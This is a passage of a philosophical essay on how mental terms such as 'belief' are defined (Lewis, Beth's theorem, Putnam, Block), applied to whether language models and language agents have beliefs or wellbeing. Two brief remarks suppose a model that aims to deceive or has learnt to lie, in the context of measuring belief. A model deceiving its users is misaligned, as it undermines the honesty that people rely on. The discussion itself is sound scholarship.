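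The uniqueness requirement applies within one creature, or one species, at a time. Lewis allowed that a different neural state might occupy the role of belief in a different organism. But if a single woman had two pairs of states that each realised the theory, he would have to conclude that "her belief that it will rain" names nothing. That seems severe when she looks at the sky and takes her umbrella like everybody else. Lewis proposed testing his account by finding out whether people who learnt that a theory had several realisations would call it false, as he expected, or true, as Carnap's account implies. I suspect that many people would still call everyday psychology true.

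### Old words instead of observational ones

Lewis called the words that a theory introduces T-terms and all other words O-terms. O-terms are like Hempel's basic terms, old words that people already understood when the theory came along, and Lewis warned against reading "O" as "observational". One of his examples is a theory that posits hormones, which it describes as substances that specified cells secrete and that regulate the rates of specified chemical reactions. Nobody can see the rate of a chemical reaction, but biologists understood the phrase before they had the word "hormone", and the definition requires only that. T-terms do not have to name hidden things either, since the detective's X, Y and Z are people in the drawing room.

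A role definition doesn't have to use words for observable things. "Umbrella" applies to things people can see, but "cause" probably doesn't, and the definition of B would be no worse if none of its words did. It does need some non-logical words that keep their ordinary meaning, however. Papineau (1996) points out in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that if we replaced all of them with variables, nothing would remain to pick out one set of things. He thinks words for physical connections, such as "causes", have to be among those that keep their meaning.

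Since old words may themselves be mental, Lewis defines mental terms with old words that are sufficient for describing stimuli, responses and causal relations. (A weather forecast would not do in place of the dark clouds, because a forecast is something that people assert.)

The semantic objector argued that a fully defined term is dispensable. Lewis agreed that definitions make it possible to do without the defined words, but he preferred to call them a vindication, since to define such words is "to show that there is no good reason to want to do without them". If the theory of belief and desire is true, "belief" names a real state, which causes people to take umbrellas whether or not anyone has a short name for it. The definition therefore makes only the word dispensable, whereas the objector needed to show that the inner state plays no part in causing behavior.

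### What Beth's theorem rules out

Functionalists often say that a psychological theory implicitly defines mental terms, and some add that these terms cannot be explicitly defined in non-mental words. In 1953, the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved a theorem that makes it hard to hold both views. The theorem concerns first-order theories, in which "all" and "some" range over individuals, such as people or rats, and not over their properties.

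Suppose that such a theory, T, contains the predicate B along with other terms. T implicitly defines B if the other terms settle what B applies to. That is, whenever two situations both make T true, contain the same individuals and agree on every other term, they also agree on B. According to the theorem, there is then a formula φ, containing only the other terms, such that T implies

for every x, B(x) ↔ φ(x)

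This is an explicit definition. For a theory with finitely many postulates, a short proof uses another theorem of William Craig's:

1. Make a copy of T, T′, in which a new predicate B′ replaces B and everything else stays the same.
2. Since the other terms settle what B applies to, T and T′ together imply that anything that is B is also B′.
3. So, for any individual a, "T and B(a)" implies "if T′, then B′(a)".
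4. Those two sentences share only the other terms and the name a. By Craig's theorem, there is a sentence φ(a) in the shared vocabulary that "T and B(a)" implies and that in turn implies "if T′, then B′(a)".
5. Change B′ back to B. Then T implies that B(a) is true if and only if φ(a) is.

The behaviourist's umbrella formulas, B ↔ (W → U) and W ↔ (B → U), do not meet this condition. When the woman leaves her umbrella at home, the formulas do not determine whether she has the belief, so they do not define B in terms of conduct, either implicitly or explicitly. Her conduct and her want together do determine whether she has it, and the first formula is an explicit definition of B, but it contains W.

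By Beth's theorem, a first-order theory that implicitly defines belief in non-mental terms also provides an explicit definition in those terms. Bealer (1978), in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism*, argues that neither belief nor desire has an explicit definition that appeals only to behavioural inputs. For example, going without food might produce a desire for food in someone who believes that food will relieve her hunger, but not in someone who believes that it will give her painful cramps. Critics have used this to argue that functionalism is inconsistent, because functionalists deny that mental terms reduce to non-mental ones, but if their theory defines mental terms, Beth's theorem implies that they do reduce. According to the abstract published by AAP (2026), speakers at a philosophy conference in July 2026 replied that the argument fails.

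I think the critics are right about the logic but few functionalists need to worry. Functionalists who want to avoid explicit definitions gain little by denying that psychology is a first-order theory. Lewis's version does quantify over states and contnain words such as "because", but quantifying over states makes explicit definitions easier to write, as his own definitions of B and W show. The better reply is that such definitions do not amount to the reduction that functionalists reject. They translate "belief" into talk of inner states and their causes, not just conduct, and they do not tie belief to any particular physical state. Mental terms are still defined "only implicitly" in the modest sense that speakers learn a pattern of connections and nobody ever writes down φ, which might be unmanageably long.

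In a later reply to Michael Tooley, Bealer defends the stronger claim that mental properties can be defined only by how they interact with one another. His main argument is about self-consciousness. If "belief" named whatever state occupies the role, he argues, that underlying state would wrongly be part of the content of a person's thoughts about her own mind. But the detective's listeners can think about X without knowing that he is Plum, so it is not obvious that a person who thinks about her belief must think of it as a brain state.

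### Common sense or scientific psychology

This leaves open which theory supplies the roles, and Lewis used common sense. He proposed to collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and responses cause one another, and classifications such as "toothache is a kind of pain", including only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. His hypothesis was that mental words mean what they would mean if someone had introduced them in a theory to explain what people do, though he didn't believe this had happened. The only evidence he offered was that many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible, which we should expect if the platitudes connecting mental states with conduct sound true by definition. On this account, pain and belief exist only if most of the platitudes about them are true.

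Others take the roles from experimental psychology, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls psychofunctionalism. This lets scientists correct and add to common beliefs about mental states. But if the role of belief includes, say, the rate at which people forget, then a creature that reasons and acts as people do but never forgets has no beliefs. Ned Block called this fault "chauvinism". It is also hard to see how such details could be part of the meaning of a word that children use correctly.

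Hilary Putnam's early version of functionalism defined a mental state as one of the states in a machine table, an idea from computing. The table lists the next state and the output for each state and input. On this view, believing that it will rain is a disposition to take an umbrella after looking at the weather report if one also wants to stay dry. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the states in such a table are total states of the machine, while a person is in many mental states at once. This is one reason most functionalists now prefer Ramsey sentences.

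### Which assumptions belong to the definition

The toy theory has four lines, but people assume hundreds of things about beliefs. They assume that someone who believes something will usually say so if asked, that people forget some of what they believe, and perhaps that each belief is a separate state with its own causes and effects. If the definition includes all of these assumptions and even one is false, then nobody believes anything. With too few assumptions, several different states may fit the definition.

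Lewis had two ways of dealing with this. He let a term name whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided that it comes near enough, so that "X" still names Plum if the detective has merely got the time of the bomb wrong. He also suggested that a set of states need satisfy only most of the platitudes. Papineau objects that "most" draws a line at exactly half, that there is no good way to count assumptions, and that Lewis gives them all equal weight. (The last complaint is not quite fair. Lewis considered making some platitudes compulsory, such as the one that nobody believes she is in pain without being in pain, though he did not commit himself to it.)

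Papineau's own view is that the definitions really are imprecise and that this usually does no harm. In his simplest model, some assumptions definitely belong to the definition (the "yes" group), some definitely do not (the "no" group), and for the rest there is no fact of the matter (the "perhaps" group). The imprecision is harmless under two conditions:

- exactly one thing satisfies the "yes" assumptions;
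- that same thing also satisfies the "yes" and "perhaps" assumptions taken together.

The term then refers to the same thing however much of the "perhaps" group the definition includes. For "atom", the "yes" group might be that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. It is unclear whether "atoms have nuclei" is also part of the definition, but this doesn't affect what "atom" refers to, because everything that satisfies the other three statements has a nucleus. The definition also doesn't make atomic theory true by convention. Chemists had to discover that things with those three features exist, and the definition only settles that any such things are atoms.

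These conditions do not always hold. Several kinds of DNA segment satisfy the undisputed assumptions about genes, so the "yes" group is too weak to select one. In other cases a "perhaps" assumption is false. People once took both heat ("caloric") and electricity to be fluids, and neither is. Scientists concluded that caloric does not exist but electricity does, and Papineau can find no principle behind the difference. He suspects that it depended on whether the scientists wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it.

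"Belief" may be such a term. Connectionist models of the mind, in which many simple connected units process information together, have led some philosophers to doubt that people have any inner states with the causal structure that beliefs are supposed to have. Papineau does not share this doubt. But if it were correct, and if that structure were in the "perhaps" group, the question of whether people have beliefs would have no answer until somebody made the definition more precise.

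His reassurance depends on the same state filling the different parts of the role. In people this mostly seems to happen, since whatever leads a woman to say that it will rain also leads her to take an umbrella. In a language model, the state that best separates true statements from false ones might not be the state that governs what the model writes. It would then matter a good deal which assumptions belong to the definition of "belief", although this has seldom mattered for people.

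### Four conditions for belief in a language model

Decision theorists can find out what a person believes by offering her a choice of bets. If she would rather have a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true, she thinks P the more likely. A language model cannot collect its winnings, and it is unclear that it would care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose to look inside the model for a representation of truth, which would be some way in which the network marks a statement as true or false and then uses the mark. They set four conditions for treating a representation as belief-like:

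- **Accuracy:** the statements it marks as true are mostly true, on subjects where the model should be expected to know.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts are roughly consistent with one another, stay the same when somebody rephrases a statement, and extend to statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".
- **Uniformity:** the same representation, read in the same way, works for different subjects, e.g. for cities as well as for numbers.
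- **Use:** the model tends to use the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, to determine its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate what it means for a model to use a representation as a belief with a prompt about someone who is leaving the house in the rain, does not want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers find the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it in the direction that represents falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. In this example, the prompt supplies the desire to stay dry. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that without a desire it is hard to predict what a change of belief would do, because true beliefs are as useful to a model that aims to deceive as to one that aims to inform.

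This is recognisably a role definition. Accuracy relates the state to the world, coherence relates such states to one another, and use relates them to output, much as Lewis's platitudes connect mental states with stimuli, with each other and with responses. Uniformity is different, because someone whose brain stored beliefs about cities in one way and beliefs about numbers in another could satisfy every platitude about belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say that this condition is pragmatic, since researchers could do little with a representation that they had to find afresh for each topic. This gives researchers a good reason to look for a uniform representation, but not to conclude that a model without one has no beliefs.

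The accuracy requirement is also partly a matter of convenience. A model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods might draw reasonable conclusions from them, and it would be natural to say that it had false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided against it largely because reasonableness is harder to test.

A representation can satisfy each of the four conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and the more fully it satisfies them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. Lewis also allowed imperfect fits, but he accepted only the closest one, and only if it was close enough. Herrmann and Levinstein don't specify how well a representation must satisfy the conditions or how much weight each condition carries. If one representation in a network scored high on accuracy and low on use, and another did the reverse, their conditions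 would not determine which was the model's belief. Papineau would expect the word "belief" to need refining in such a case. Researchers have begun to test representations in real networks against some of these conditions, with mixed results.

### Whether belief must aim at truth

A state might meet all four conditions and still, according to some philosophers, not be a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that beliefs have truth as their standard of correctness. Someone who falsely imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake, but if he believes it, his belief is defective just because it is false. They argue that a model that has only learnt to predict text has no states of this kind, even if its internal states represent the world, because those states serve to help it match its training data. If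 a simple but false picture of the world helped it do so better than a true one, there would be nothing wrong with the false picture.

Hofweber and colleagues leave open the possibility that some language models have beliefs. After the initial training, developers often have people rate a model's answers and adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the internal states are for. The same may happen in a model that receives images from a camera, or in one whose developers chose its training text because it was true, rather than using text that merely happened to be true. They admit that these kinds of training may still select for something short of truth, since raters reward what they think is true and a camera records only how things look.

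The objection is right that a causal role leaves out what a state is for, because that depends on the state's history. Oddly, though, if two networks had exactly the same multipliers, one because its developers trained it for truthfulness and the other by an extraordinary coincidence, only one of them might have beliefs, even though both would do the same things for the same internal reasons. Human beliefs also pose a difficulty for the objection. Herrmann and Levinstein, answering critics who say that language models merely predict text, observe that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that tracking the truth is not the same as having it as a standard. They would then have to explain how human beliefs acquired that standard from a process that did not aim at truth, and why predicting text could not confer it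 in a similar way.

For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues define how strongly a model believes a proposition p by asking it "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability that it gives to answers that assent, and ds(p) the total probability of answers that dissent. The strength of the belief is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and the rest to evasive replies, its strength of belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. They acknowledge that the formula does not work for a model that has learnt to lie. The formula is nearly a behavioural definition, and such definitions usually fail in cases of deception.

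### Language agents and moral status

The choice of definition could have moral consequences. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. Their main example is a set of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town, Smallville. Each agent has a file of English sentences about what it has observed and what it wants. The program gives the relevant sentences to the language model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it went round the town inviting residents and asking what activities they would like.

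The most natural proposal is that such an agent believes that P if its memory contains a sentence meaning that P, and desires that P if its memory contains "You desire that P". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask what the main theories of belief and desire imply about these states.

| Theory | What belief and desire require | Do language agents have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to act and think | acting in ways that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true | yes |
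| Interpretationism | behaviour that makes sense as rational in the light of the beliefs and desires | yes |
| Dispositions that include conscious experience | the above dispositions, and being disposed to have certain experiences | borderline at most, unless the agents are conscious |
| Jerry Fodor's representationalism | inner states with content and causal powers that largely fit common-sense psychology | yes |
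| Lewis's role definition | states that occupy the roles in common-sense platitudes | yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | states that occupy the roles in the scientific psychology of humans | perhaps not |

The theories in the "yes" rows do not provide independent support, because most of them try to capture the same everyday assumptions, and the programmers designed the agents' memory to fit those assumptions. Lewis's requirement of a unique realisation may also be a problem. When the language model processes "You desire that there be a party", it computes hidden states that also help to bring the party about, so it is not clear whether the desire is the sentence in the file or something in the network.

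Role definitions may also attribute mental states to too many things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who gives her characters precise beliefs and desires and works out step by step what each would do. The characters seem to have states with the right roles, but hardly anyone thinks that they have minds. To exclude them, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest also requiring that the explanation of a system's behaviour not depend on somebody else's mental states about that behaviour, as the explanation of a puppet's movements depends on the puppeteer's. This condition excludes the characters, but it may exclude some language agents too. If the language model has beliefs about what a person with the agent's goals would do next, its relation to the agent is much like the novelist's relation to her characters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model on its own has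 desires stable enough to make it an agent, but it would need only beliefs to be in the novelist's position.

The argument from desire to moral status relies on wellbeing, i.e. whether things can go well or badly for the agent. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the desires of the one living it, so if the Smallville agent really wants its party to succeed, a successful party is good for it. If wellbeing consists instead of goods such as knowledge and achievement, an agent with beliefs might have some of them. If it consists of pleasure, whether language agents can have wellbeing depends on what pleasure is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents probably lack pleasure if it is a distinctive feeling, but may have it if it consists in wanting the experience one is having.

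*AI Wellbeing* gives several arguments against the common reply that nothing can go well or badly for a thing without conscious experience. One imagines a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then acquires a single unchanging experience of a white visual field. It is hard to believe that this addition could make its satisfied desires start to matter, though someone who ties moral status to consciousness could say that only experiences connected with the desires would count. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) notes that many people regard consciousness as sufficient for moral status, but that cognitive sophistication or the satisfaction of desires might be a separate ground for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think there is a significant probability that some AI systems have wellbeing, though they do not claim to have proved it. They think the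 uncertainty may be permanent, and they recommend not making an AI system worse off without an offsetting benefit.

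## Defining a mental state by the hidden nature behind behaviour

English speakers talked about water for centuries before any of them knew that it was H₂O. They knew it only from samples such as rivers, rain and full glasses, yet the word seems to have had a definite meaning all along. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam explained that these samples fixed what "water" named. Saul Kripke reached a similar view independently. A hidden-nature definition of belief applies the same idea to the mind. On this view, people can point to believers much as they point to glasses of water, and "belief" names whatever inner kind lies behind what those believers do.

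### How samples fix what a word names

Suppose that someone teaches a child the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this liquid is water". According to Putnam, the lesson conveys a condition:

x is water ↔ x is the same liquid as the stuff in this glass

The teacher assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what other speakers call "water". If it turns out to contain gin, she will withdraw the lesson, and a "fallback" condition will apply. Putnam calls "the same liquid as" a theoretical relation, because finding out whether two liquids are the same may take a great deal of scientific work, and later work can always overturn the answer.

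Putnam then imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a long chemical formula, XYZ for short. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Two men living that year, one on each planet, might have been alike in every thought and feeling. Putnam holds that their word "water" would still have applied to different liquids, because each man had learnt it from samples on his own planet. What a word applies to therefore depends partly on what the samples are really like, not only on what speakers have in mind.

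The condition also has to cover situations that never arise, and there are two ways to read it. Let W be any possible world, i.e. any way things might have been:

1. something in W is water ↔ it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass in W;
2. something in W is water ↔ it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass in the actual world.

Putnam chooses the second reading, which makes "water" a rigid designator. This is Kripke's name for a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world where it refers to anything. If water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else, although only experiments could reveal this. In a passage Putnam quotes, Kripke adds that a description can fix what a name refers to without being synonymous with it. So someone might pick out a mental state as "the one that makes people take umbrellas" and still talk sensibly about a person who is in that state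 but leaves her umbrella at home.

Practical tests work the same way as the glass. Suppose Archimedes had a piece of metal that passed every test for gold he knew, but that modern chemists can easily distinguish from gold. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold. If someone had shown him that it vaporised at a different temperature from his other samples, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold, even without a theory of metals. He would have had no reason for doubt if by "gold" he had meant whatever passed his tests.

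### From polio to belief

Putnam applied this idea to the mind before the theory of "water" appeared. In *Psychological Concepts, Explication, and Ordinary Language*, Putnam (1957) asked whether it makes sense to say that Jones shows all the symptoms of anger but may not really be angry. An extreme behaviourist would say it does not. Putnam compared anger with polio at a stage when doctors are fairly sure that a virus causes the disease but do not know which one. They can still say that a patient has every symptom but may not have polio, because he may turn out not to have the virus. Putnam suggested that "anger" similarly means a state of the cerebral cortex that nobody can yet define.

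The plainest semantic objection to this is that it isn't obvious how anyone can mean something they can't define. Putnam agrees that nobody could give "glub" a meaning by announcing that it stands for a physical state that can't yet be defined. But people can partly specify such a word's meaning by listing symptoms and supposing that a single state causally explains them. They then revise the list as they learn more, adding an indicator if it helps to predict the ones they already accept and dropping one if it correlates less and less with the newer ones. If the indicators separate into groups that correlate well internally but poorly with each other, they split the term in two.

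The corresponding definition of belief is

x is a belief ↔ x is a state of the same inner kind as the states that produce our sample believers' conduct

The sample believers are ordinary people who, when the sky darkens, say that it will rain, bring in the washing and take umbrellas. The definition has the link with observation that the objection requires, because we identify the samples by their observed behaviour. But "belief" does not mean that behaviour, so a description of the behaviour cannot replace the word.

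Putnam (1965) argues in *Brains and Behavior* that mental events are not logical constructions out of behaviour, because causes are not logical constructions out of their effects. Behaviourists had hoped to translate talk about mental events into talk about behaviour, as logicians translate talk about numbers into talk about sets by constructing numbers out of sets. But if pain is what normally makes people wince and groan, a statement about pain is not a statement about wincing. Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but suppress every sign of it except a calm verbal report. People could not have learnt the word "pain" as they did if nobody had ever winced, but it doesn't follow that there could be no pain without wincing.

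A behaviourist might reply that a term like "polio" first means a set of symptoms and changes its meaning when scientists find the virus. This would mean that doctors who said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" before the discovery were wrong, since some people with those symptoms did not have the virus, and that a doctor who saw all the textbook symptoms and said "this may not be polio" was contradicting himself. It is much more natural to say that all these doctors were right. The earlier paper adds that people who find they have relied on a poor indicator say "I was mistaken", which would be odd if they had merely redefined a word.

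Putnam admits that the comparison with diseases is imperfect, because a man can have polio, but not a severe pain, without knowing it. Belief is arguably closer to polio in this respect. Someone may sincerely say that the ice is safe, then discover that he doesn't really believe this when he can't bring himself to step onto it.

The samples can also come from inner perception instead of behaviour. Kriegel, in *Brentano's Concept of Mind*, attributes a similar account of the mental in general to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. On Kriegel's reading, people first pick out mental phenomena by inner perception, and these phenomena turn out to share intentionality, which means that they are directed at something, as a belief about rain is directed at rain. Anything with intentionality then counts as mental, whether or not anyone can introspect it. Whether the samples come from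 watching people or from introspection, they are human, so a language model has beliefs only if it resembles people internally in the relevant way.

### Block's lookup machine

The best-known argument that what happens inside a system matters, even when its behaviour is right, is the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, and he argues against the view that it is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He makes this view as strong as he can. He grants that behaviourists can define "sensible" without circularity. He also speaks of a capacity rather than a disposition, so that a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, still counts as intelligent. The umbrella objection also fails against this view, because it is hard to see what combination of beliefs and desires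 would enable an unintelligent being to reply sensibly to everything.

He then describes a machine:

1. English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many conversations that two parties could type in an hour.
2. A large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which the second party's remarks are sensible. To make them convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
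3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

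Block anticipates the objection that he has merely proposed a new meaning for "intelligent". He answers with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves in his game with the other. People who learn of this method stop thinking that Jones is a genius, without feeling that they have changed the meaning of any word. In a note, however, Block says that the lookup machine's essential fault is the extreme simplicity of its information processing, not copying. The machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers.

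The machine is also absurdly large. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers could save space by arranging the conversations as a branching tree, with one stored reply to each thing the judge might say, but fifty remarks from the judge would still require about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

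Block replies that behaviourists meant to analyse a concept, so a counterexample need only be logically possible. This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence in terms of behaviour, but it doesn't refute the claim that in our universe a system that can reply sensibly to anything for an hour is almost certainly not looking up its answers. So behaviour could be excellent evidence of intelligence even though intelligence does not consist in behaviour.

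The same arithmetic shows that a language model is not a lookup machine of this kind. Even a model with a trillion multipliers contains only 10¹² numbers, far too few to store 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. A model might still resemble a smaller machine that Block mentions, which combines a small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks and only has to converse as well as most people do. He takes the tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock question. The arithmetic does not rule this out, because whether a model works this way depends on its internal processing.

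Block's argument shows that no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence, but it doesn't show that all intelligent beings process information in the same way. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Their psychologists and ours discover that the two species think by very different mechanisms. One species might reason directly with sentences of a natural language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His argument rules out one way of producing sensible replies and leaves open how many other ways would count as intelligent.

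The argument also does not favour hidden-nature definitions over role definitions. The lookup machine has no state that combines with different desires to produce different replies, so it does not satisfy Lewis's platitudes about belief either. To show that something besides causal role matters, we would need a system whose inner states have the right causes and effects but the wrong nature. Block had earlier proposed such a case, a robot controlled by an army of people who each carry out one small part of a person's machine table. He doubted that the robot had a mind. William Lycan replied that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, it would seem just as absurd that the movements around you could amount to an experience. Block concedes that intuitions about such creatures are too easy to manipulate to be sufficient evidence by themselves, and he thinks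 that some such creatures would be intelligent. The case for looking inside a system is therefore strong, but the case for looking beyond the causal roles of what we find there is much weaker.

### Which of the many inner kinds

When a teacher points to a glass and says "this liquid", the learner can tell from the word "liquid" which similarity matters, but the word does not fully settle what counts as the same liquid. *Illusory Essences* (Brick, Hood and colleagues, 2021) points out that even hydrogen comes in three isotopes with different structures and properties. Water whose hydrogen is mostly the heavy isotope deuterium is the same liquid as rainwater by one standard but not by another, and nothing people did in 1750 determined which standard they meant.

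There are many more candidates for the hidden nature of belief. When a woman believes that it will rain, certain neurons are firing or connected in a certain way. The same state plays a part in some computation, perhaps one that stores an item and retrieves it when a plan depends on it. The state also represents rain. Our other sample believers presumably have states that are alike in all three respects, and the believers share much else, such as being mammals. We can't tell from the samples alone whether "belief" names a neural kind, a computational kind or a representational kind.

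A defender could say that the right kind is the one that explains the conduct. Putnam used this idea to exclude some candidates, such as a state of the eye that is perfectly correlated with seeing blue but lies too far from the central processes to be the sensation of blue. But the idea does not decide between the three levels, since each explains something. The woman's neurons explain why alcohol impairs her reasoning. The computation may explain how long she takes to recall the forecast. The fact that the state represents rain explains why it leads her both to take an umbrella and to cancel a picnic. Most people who talk about belief want to explain conduct of this last sort, which is a good reason to choose the representational level. However, the choice of kind then depends on our interests as well as on the samples.

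Judgements about imaginary cases are also relevant. If we would say without hesitation that the Martians have beliefs, we probably never used "belief" to mean a kind of neural state. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that the same type of mental state may occur in physically different kinds of system. This is the standard objection to the identity theory, which equates each type of mental state with a type of neural state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the identity theory seems to entail that creatures with brains unlike ours cannot share our beliefs, however much they resemble us in behaviour and internal organisation.

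Defenders of hidden-nature definitions can accept this and say that the shared nature is a form of internal organisation. Their view is then very close to psychofunctionalism, except that the samples, rather than a psychological theory, fix what the word names. So if psychologists have described the organisation wrongly, people still have beliefs, and the psychologists have a false theory of them.

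Block offers a compromise in another note. He would argue that "intelligence" refers to whatever natural kind our own information processing belongs to, provided that kind meets a minimal description. Similarly, tigers might conceivably turn out to be automata, but not ideas. He thinks a lookup machine fails the minimal description for intelligence. A parallel proposal for belief might require that the hidden kind at least be able to guide action. This would exclude some candidates, but deciding what the minimal description contains is much the same problem as deciding which platitudes belong in a role definition.

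### Samples with nothing in common

There might also be no single kind to find. Jewellers applied the word "jade" to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, long before anyone could distinguish them. Putnam says his definition of a disease leaves open whether the symptoms have one cause or several. Psychology may already have examples. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi 2024) reports a suggestion that memory is not a natural kind (a real grouping, not just a convenient one), although memory for episodes and memory for facts may each be one. Others say that emotion is not a natural kind either, but that fear and sadness may be. Sceptics have attacked several of psychology's central categories, but Khalidi notes that none has lost general acceptance among researchers.

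"Belief" could divide in a similar way. Suppose that one kind of inner state produces what people sincerely say and another produces what they do without reflection. The man on the ice would then have a belief of the first kind that the ice is safe, and a belief of the second kind that it is not, and there would be nothing puzzling about him. If the samples turned out to involve dozens of unrelated kinds, splitting the word would be no help. People would probably fall back on conduct or causal role, which would mean giving up the hidden-nature definition. (Whether they should say instead that there are no beliefs depends on one's theory of reference.)

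These outcomes are less dramatic on the looser idea of kinds that many philosophers of science hold. According to Khalidi, they think few kinds have a property that all members and only members possess. Instead, they think members share a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because they are causally connected. A system could then have only some of these properties, and there might be no sharp answer to whether its states were beliefs.

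Even "water" may not work quite as Putnam thought. Khalidi describes experiments from 1994 in which the psychologist Barbara Malt asked adults how much H₂O various liquids contain and whether each is water. People counted sewer water as water but not tea or saliva, even though they thought that tea and saliva are almost entirely H₂O and that sewer water contains much less. A liquid's source and use seem to matter as well as its composition. A defender of Putnam could reply that tea is mostly water and that we call it "tea" because this is more informative. That may be right about tea, but it does not explain why people count sewer water as water when they think it contains less H₂O.

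### Whether a placeholder explains anything

In the meantime, "belief" is a placeholder for a nature that nobody can describe, and psychologists have warned about such placeholders. Brick and colleagues describe psychological essentialism, the tendency to believe that we discover certain categories rather than create them, and that an inner essence makes their members what they are. Young children already show this tendency when they think that a horse with painted stripes is still a horse. It is probably useful for learning about animals, but Brick and colleagues argue that it misleads scientists, because a label for something complicated can feel like an explanation of it. Biologists once had an illusion of understanding life because they attributed it to "vital forces", and Brick and colleagues think that words such as "attention", "intelligence" and "depression" can have the same effect.

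Brick and colleagues contrast two theories of why a set of symptoms occurs together. In one, a single underlying cause produces them all; in the other, the symptoms cause each other. A depressed man might sleep badly, which makes him tired, which keeps him at home, which lowers his mood and makes him sleep worse. His depression need not be anything beyond these symptoms and their effects on each other. The symptoms would be correlated under either theory, so the correlation is no reason to assume an essence. Brick and colleagues do accept some syndromes, such as Down syndrome, which has a coherent set of symptoms with a consistent origin. But they cite a study of about six million people in Denmark, which found that people with one mental disorder usually have others as well. They think this partly explains why searches for biological markers of particular disorders have mostly failed.

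The same doubt applies to belief. A woman says that it will rain, takes an umbrella and moves the washing indoors. One inner state may have caused all three actions. Or something else may have prompted her to say it, and she then acted consistently with what she had said. Anyone who defines belief by the hidden nature behind behaviour is assuming that the first explanation is correct.

This is a fair warning about explanations, but a definition does not have to explain anything. The word "polio" did not explain why children became paralysed, but doctors who used it assumed a common cause, and they could have been wrong about that. Similarly, "she took the umbrella because she believed it would rain" explains little if a belief is just whatever inner state usually causes such behaviour. It still implies that the cause was of the same kind as in the other cases, and not that she was returning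 the umbrella to a friend. The illusion arises when people treat the assumption of a common cause as a finding.

It is harder to say how anyone would find out that the assumption was wrong. Khalidi discusses psychologists who define intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures. By that definition the test cannot fail to measure intelligence, so its results are no evidence about whether intelligence is a real kind. To find that out, the psychologists need to look for other properties that go with intelligence and that the test does not measure. Gessell (2021), in *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, is pessimistic about knowing whether psychology's basic scheme of concepts is correct. He argues that this difficulty pushes us towards instrumentalism, the view that mental categories are useful tools that need not correspond to real divisions.

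Some critics suggest that philosophers' intuitions about cases like Twin Earth come from the essentialist tendency. If they are right, our conviction that XYZ is not water is poor evidence that kinds have essences. It may still be good evidence about the meaning of "water", since a word's meaning depends largely on how its users are inclined to classify things. The critics' argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that belief has a hidden nature than to the claim that people use "belief" as if it had one.

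### A language model with the right conduct

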